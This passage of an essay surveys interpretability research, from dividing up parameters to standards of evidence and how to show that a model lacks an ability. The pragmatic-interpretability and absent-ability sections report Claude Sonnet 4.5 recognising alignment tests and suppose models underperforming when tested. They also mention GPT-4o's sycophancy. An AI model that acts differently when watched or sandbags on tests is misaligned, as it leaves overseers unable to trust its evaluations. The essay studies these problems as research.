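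Sharkey tentatively proposes dividing up a network's parameters instead of its activations. The pieces should add up to the original parameters, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each piece should be as simple as possible. For example, if one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should make no difference to an addition problem. A feature is then whatever property of the input makes the network use a particular piece. Because the pieces have to add up to a fixed set of parameters, there should be less scope for dividing them ever more finely than there is with autoencoder features.

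Shai, who led the work on belief states, replied that this did not sound very different from existing methods. When Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's proposal, it still made sense. Shai also thinks there is some evidence that the framework from neuroscience is itself wrong, because researchers have made only modest progress despite having had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on for several years.

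Sharkey answered that dividing up parameters was meant to fix certain problems, not to be a new paradigm, and that the right framework may be closer to current ideas than Shai believes. The rewritten passage suggests that we could define features by what they do in the network whether we divide up activations or parameters. Evidence that the method finds known mechanisms in large networks would be a better argument for dividing up parameters, but in June 2025 Sharkey acknowledged that the method was not yet robust or scalable enough to provide it.

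Others also see the choice of units as the main problem. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), a researcher writing as CarolusRenniusVitellius began by asking how training selects some circuits over others, and concluded that the real source of confusion was something that had seemed like a detail, deciding where one circuit ends and another begins.

### Studying how networks learn

It may be easier to understand how a network learns than what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that understanding something requires a short description of it, and that the weights may not have one.

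Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go equally well. Our knowledge of the world seems more like Go. For example, we know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and we couldn't work this out from any general principle. A network with the same knowledge has to store a great many separate facts.

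This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of everything a language model knows, but it is less convincing for individual abilities. Addition has a very short description, and researchers have found fairly short descriptions of how some small networks do it. Understanding the training code also wouldn't show whether a particular network can add, since almost the same code could train it to play Othello. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that someone may eventually find a language that describes trained networks compactly.

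Simon and colleagues also want to study learning, but they expect a theory of it to help explain the trained network. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict average properties of training, activations and weights, much as physics predicts the temperature of a gas without following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against comparing brains to gases, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells may not be. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they accept that their theory would be too low-level to explain by itself what a representation means.

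A theory could help by testing what interpretability researchers usually assume: that features are directions, that only a few matter for any one input, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of the network, and that complicated calculations consist of simpler ones. Sparse autoencoders depend on the first two assumptions. A theory might derive the four assumptions from the data and the training process, or show when they fail.

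Simon and colleagues are encouraged by evidence that networks with different designs learn similar representations, and that larger networks are more alike, although the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. The two skull networks don't necessarily contradict this, because one of them came from people choosing pictures rather than from conventional training. Networks that all learn by conventional training could still resemble each other.

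Sceptics object that decades of work have not produced a theory, and that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that much of the most useful evidence is recent, and that partial theories already help engineers choose settings for large models by experimenting on small ones. They add that even if AI works out the theory before people do, people will still need a theory they can follow to oversee AI. These are reasons to pursue a theory, but they don't yet show that it will identify the parts of a language model that do addition.

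### Describing networks first

Cammarata would rather begin with the network than with a theory or a list of expected features. On this view, researchers should study its neurons and circuits, watch how data flows through them, and use AI agents to test explanations on a large scale. Theories often follow careful description, as Newton's theory of gravity followed Kepler's description of planetary orbits. Simon and colleagues give an example from networks that sort images into categories. In 2020, researchers noticed that by the end of training, the activations for each category in the last hidden layer gather around a single point, and that these points are equally far apart. Theorists later showed why common training methods favour this arrangement.

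That description was precise enough for mathematicians to explain. A label such as "legal terms" is harder to build on because it doesn't specify which texts should activate the feature or what should happen when it is active. Researchers who describe neurons directly are also choosing the neuron as their unit, and the neuron for "John" shows that they still have to decide what counts as its function.

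Some uses of interpretability don't require settling any of this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into parts and explaining them fully, but now gives more attention to immediate safety problems, such as detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. Researchers can test such a detector on known cases of misbehaviour without agreeing on what a feature is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, ran this kind of test on neurons that seemed to respond to harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

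## What standard of evidence should a claim have to meet?

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several standards for claims about what a network has learned, and the same evidence can meet one standard and fail another. Most of these standards concern claims about a network's internals. A benchmark gives a definite measure of how often a model is right on a given set of tasks, but it is harder to say what would make an explanation of the internals correct.

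### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which reported the experiment on sentiment in a random network, proposes treating an explanation of a network as a scientist would treat an estimate from data. Researchers would first have to state three choices:

- which questions the explanation should answer, such as what the network will output for 27 + 34 if we silence a certain unit;
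- which explanations they will consider, such as all possible circuits or all linear probes;
- how they will measure error.

The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average over all the questions of D(what the network does, what e predicts)

where D is the chosen measure of error. Some familiar measures are special cases. If the questions are all interchange interventions and D counts wrong predictions, L is 1 minus the interchange-intervention accuracy.

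The choices are up to the researchers, but once they have made them, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the lowest error. They should report how large that error is, how much the result varies with the data and settings, whether the method does as well on a null model, and whether other explanations fit equally well. If others do, the researchers should list them all instead of picking one.

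The paper illustrates the last requirement with a tiny network, which we can describe in terms of addition. Suppose units A and B each switch on when the ones column of a sum produces a carry, and the network carries a 1 if either unit is on. If researchers silence everything outside a circuit, the output is still right whether the circuit contains only A, only B, or both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference could break it because the two units are exact duplicates.

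Switching on units A and B one at a time can show whether the network uses A, B or both to carry a 1 in addition. If we switch A on for a sum that has no carry, the network carries a 1 anyway, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Switching B on refutes the explanation that only A matters, so only the circuit with both units is left. Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit every result, so researchers can't narrow several such explanations down to one by running fewer tests.

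Researchers could choose the questions and candidate explanations to favour the explanation they prefer. The paper concedes this, but replies that readers would at least see that the list of candidates was short and could treat it as an assumption. A more serious problem is that nobody knows which interventions would distinguish between the explanations in a large network, as we did in the example. The paper leaves this as an open problem.

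Computation is less of an obstacle, because many null models need no retraining and as few as 20 randomised copies can be enough. If the trained network beats all 20, the p-value is below 5 percent. The paper also exempts exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test.

### Matching the claim to the method

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more concerned with how researchers word their conclusions. They use a ladder of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

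- Association: A and B go together. A probe can show that a layer's activations go with the sum.
- Intervention: changing A changes B. Ablating some heads can show that the network's answers get worse on average.
- Counterfactual: in this particular case, B would have been different if A had been different.

Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish a stronger one. A successful probe supports the claim that the sum can be read from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations of some heads changes the answers, then those heads can affect the answers. This is not enough to call them "the addition circuit", because other heads might be able to change the answers too.

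Joshi and colleagues surveyed 50 papers to see how common such wording is. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, did the first round of labelling under human oversight. Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5 percent could be read as stronger than the method supports. The gap was usually one step on the ladder, typically because researchers had intervened on a network and then described a complete mechanism.

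The figure is less exact than it looks. The labelling treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover something. A hedge such as "may encode" also did not lower a claim's rating. Without the cases that rest only on these conventions, the figure falls to 47 percent. When the same model relabelled the claims with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9 percent. Seven language models labelled the claims in this way, and their agreement about the strength of the wording fell just short of the level set in advance.

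Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the survey as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy. Several other groups have replicated the results of one paper whose wording went beyond its method. The survey does support the more modest conclusion that readers often can't tell from the wording alone what an experiment established.

The ladder comes from sciences in which nobody can rerun history, which is a fair objection to applying it to claims about particular activations in a network. A doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, but a researcher can give a network exactly the same sum again with one activation changed. Rerunning the network isn't enough, though, to test a claim that it would have answered 51 if it had missed the carry. Someone also has to say which activations represent the carry and what should stay the same when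 they change.

### Finding the network's own algorithm

Many researchers assume that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that their task is to find it. Simon and colleagues write that researchers usually assume activations store the variables of a calculation, circuits combine those variables, and the two together implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand. They add that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description.

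*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends this realist view. It distinguishes explanations that match only the network's outputs from "explanatorily faithful" ones, whose intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. The explanation that Llama 3.1 8B adds column by column could predict all of the model's correct answers and still fail this standard, because the model represents sums as positions on circles.

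Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is something for an explanation to be faithful to by adapting Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism. Putnam wrote that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to networks, which predict new cases too well for it to be a coincidence, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something real in the data. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, including after interventions, it would be a strange coincidence if the network were doing something else.

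An explanation can pass a test by coincidence. The interventions that seemed to support Stander and colleagues' account of the rearrangement networks also came out as expected on a network that the account could not describe. Passing a test is good evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would probably have failed it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model implements it. The paper proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. If the test works, researchers could apply what they learn from a small model to a larger one, but they would still have to interpret the small one.

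A realist can reply that a fact does not depend on whether anyone has found a way to test it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only when someone brings a magnet near them. Similarly, two algorithms that pass all the same tests might still differ in a way no one has yet found how to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this, but points out that a realist who wants to name the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

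A network may also be running more than one algorithm at once. Geiger and colleagues note that people describe computations at different levels of detail. Stochastic gradient descent is a general method for training networks, Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. A program can run all three at once. Similarly, it may be true that Llama 3.1 8B adds, that it adds using circles, and that the circles have certain periods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what a person already understands and wants to do with it. That is consistent with realism as long as the different explanations don't contradict each other.

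### Simplicity and other virtues

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or connects more observations. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such properties explanatory virtues and define most of them mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data researchers already have, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they collect later. Precision measures how much an explanation rules out. For example, "the answer will be 51" is more precise than "the answer will be between 50 and 70". An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

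log(accuracy) − complexity

This formula can help with the earlier question of whether to say that a network adds but made a mistake, or that it follows the rule "add, except that 27 + 34 is 51". Suppose our explanation is that the network adds correctly 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the 178 possible wrong answers at random. If it answers 51 to 27 + 34, recording that mistake takes about 14 bits. Adding the exception to our explanation would save those 14 bits, but it would take about 20 bits to specify one of the 8,100 problems and one of its 178 wrong answers, so we would need about 6 more bits overall. If the network dropped the carry in hundreds of problems, a short rule that predicted all of those mistakes would be well worth adding.

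The result can depend on how we measure complexity. We could count the parts of an explanation, measure the length of its description, or find the shortest program that generates it. In the earlier example, a network represented two-digit numbers with 19 directions, but a sparse autoencoder learned 90 features, one for each number. If we count active features, the autoencoder's account of 57 is simpler, because it uses one feature instead of two. If we measure description length, both accounts need about 6.5 bits to specify which features are active, but the autoencoder's account has to list 90 directions and the other only 19. The account that is true of this network therefore has the shorter description.

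Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length reduced unwanted splitting of features in real autoencoders, though they say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. Of the methods they compare, they consider compact proofs especially promising because a good proof must be both accurate and short. They find circuits weak at unification because researchers usually study circuits one at a time and pay little attention to how they relate.

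The main objection is that simplicity may be a poor guide to trained networks, because nobody designed them to be simple. Llama 3 8B seems to add using many narrow rules, so the simplest explanation of its right answers, that it follows one general procedure, is probably wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim only that a simpler explanation is more likely to be true if everything else is equal, which it isn't here, because the simple explanation fits the model's neurons badly. The virtues also can't settle every tie. In the carry example, the explanation with only A and the one with only B are equally simple and equally accurate, and both are wrong.

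### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria from ordinary science. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a specific test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and on somewhat different inputs. It should also be predictive, meaning researchers can use it to predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried yet.

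An example about bias shows why prediction matters. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. Suppose researchers find a neuron responsible for this choice, but in all their examples the doctors are men and the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Repeating the experiment on the same kind of example can't distinguish these explanations, but a test with a male nurse could, because they predict different results.

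Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods, and none meets all three criteria. Concept bottleneck models, which must base their predictions on expert-labelled concepts such as features of a knee X-ray, are falsifiable but not predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they find depend on the data used to train them. In one case, researchers studying chats found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention maps, which show which words a model draws on, fail all three criteria. Probes get only a "maybe" for being falsifiable and predictive.

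These ratings summarise an argument and are not measurements. They also seem to apply the criteria to the wrong thing, since whether a claim could turn out to be wrong depends more on the claim than on the method. "This feature represents legal terms" is much harder to refute than "A linear probe on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B will recover the sum for new pairs of numbers", which is easy to test and could easily be false. The ratings are more useful as a warning about the kinds of claims a method tends to produce. For example, people often use attention maps to suggest what a model is doing without specifying what result would prove the suggestion wrong.

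### Usefulness on a concrete task

Another option is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains why a team that once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks now works on proxy tasks. Researchers can measure these tasks today and use them as stand-ins for a goal they can't yet test, such as preventing future models from recognising safety tests.

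Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behaviour. The result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use them again without a detailed account of how it recognises a test.

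The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. According to Nanda, the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve how well they reconstructed activations and learned little. It learned more by trying to use them, which revealed a difference that reconstruction scores would not have shown. The autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simple methods such as linear probes worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

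A model can improve on a benchmark without gaining the ability it is supposed to measure, just as people can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. Probes built on autoencoder features, for example, have failed on new kinds of data. A useful result can also need a control. With Sonnet 4.5, one could subtract a random direction of the same size and check that it does not have the same effect.

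Nanda agrees that a proxy is worth using only if there is good reason to think it tracks the real goal. But choosing a good proxy requires some idea of why a method works and when it will stop working, which the other standards are meant to provide.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends theory more strongly, comparing doing without it to structural engineers claiming that they don't need models of wind shear. But if a livelihood depended on judging the risk from a particular model, Potts would in the near term rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose the model's weaknesses, and would invest in interpretability for when such testing begins to fail. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, the fix did not involve finding a circuit.

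### What would each standard require for addition?

The table gives a plausible reading of what each standard would require before we say that a network has learned to add.

| Standard | What it would require | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical inference | Low error on a stated set of sums and interventions, a better result than randomised networks, and a list of other explanations that fit as well | One circuit that gives the right sums |
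| Matching claims to methods | Wording that goes no further than the experiment | A probe as evidence that a layer computes the sum |
| Realism about algorithms | Internal values that match the steps of a procedure for adding | The same answers as that procedure |
| Explanatory virtues | A short explanation that covers many sums and gets worse if anyone changes it slightly | A long list of sums and exceptions |
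| Falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction | Correct predictions about untried sums, including the mistakes, that other researchers can check | A description fitted to sums already tested |
| Usefulness | Better results than simpler methods on a task such as finding wrong totals in invoices | An explanation that helps with no task |

The standards can give different verdicts on a network that has memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums. The network would be perfectly useful to someone who only adds two-digit numbers. A realist would say that it looks up sums rather than calculating them. Someone who cares about explanatory virtues would object that there is no shorter description of what the network does than a list of its 8,100 entries. The statistical standard can't be applied until someone decides whether the questions include longer sums.

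Some of the requirements are also too strict for some claims. A company that wants to use a model to total invoices mainly needs to know how often the totals are right. It can check them with a calculator, and a method based on the model's activations is unlikely to do better. The company needs to know more about how the model computes totals only if it wants to predict errors on invoices unlike those it has tested.

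Most of the standards are compatible, and a careful study could meet several. Their proponents disagree mainly about what to do when two explanations pass every available test. The statistical view is that researchers should report both. A realist would keep looking for a test that distinguishes them, and a pragmatist would use whichever works better until the difference matters for some task.

### Showing that an ability is absent

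It is harder to show that a network lacks an ability than to show that it has one, because a claim that the ability is absent covers every prompt, tool and amount of effort that anyone might use. Failed tests can still make the ability unlikely, but how unlikely depends on whether those tests would have revealed the ability if the network had it.

A negative result means little without evidence about how sensitive the tests are. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some ability, and it then fails our tests. If the tests would reveal the ability 90 percent of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2 percent. If they would reveal it only half the time, the chance is still 11 percent. The best evidence of sensitivity comes from running the same tests on a system known to have the ability, much as Quirke checked that activation transfers could detect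 a real "task" pattern. This check may not be possible for an ability that no model is yet known to have.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on alignment tests was a false negative. Tests of a dangerous ability could mislead in a similar way if a model performed worse when it recognised a test, or if the testers put in less effort than someone who wanted to misuse the model. Effort matters even if the model behaves the same way during tests and in real use. A model that has failed almost 3,000 times in a row might still succeed once in a thousand attempts, and at that rate someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If that person can recognise a success, the testers have to make at least as many attempts to rule out that outcome.

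In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology. That threshold concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement but doubts that the tests used for such judgements would catch a step change in advance.

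The judgement is about a model that exists, so accepting it is consistent with sharing the doubt about models that don't exist yet. If a task has many steps that all have to go right, as in the earlier example of adding long numbers column by column, a model can improve gradually at the steps while testers who look only at the whole task see almost no progress and then a large jump.

Testing the steps separately would give earlier warning in this case, but only if the testers knew the steps, which is difficult when the concern is something new. Progress on a step can also be sudden. In the experiment with robot-sorting puzzles, a test result from just before the model's success rate rose sharply would have been accurate but soon out of date.

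Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability should report which version was tested, what tools it had, how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability, and how they know the tests would have detected it. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A 2 percent chance that a model can add after all would rarely matter, but the same chance that it can help design a new biological weapon could be a good reason not to release it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about interpretability, where the evidence that researchers demand depends partly on how people will use the result.
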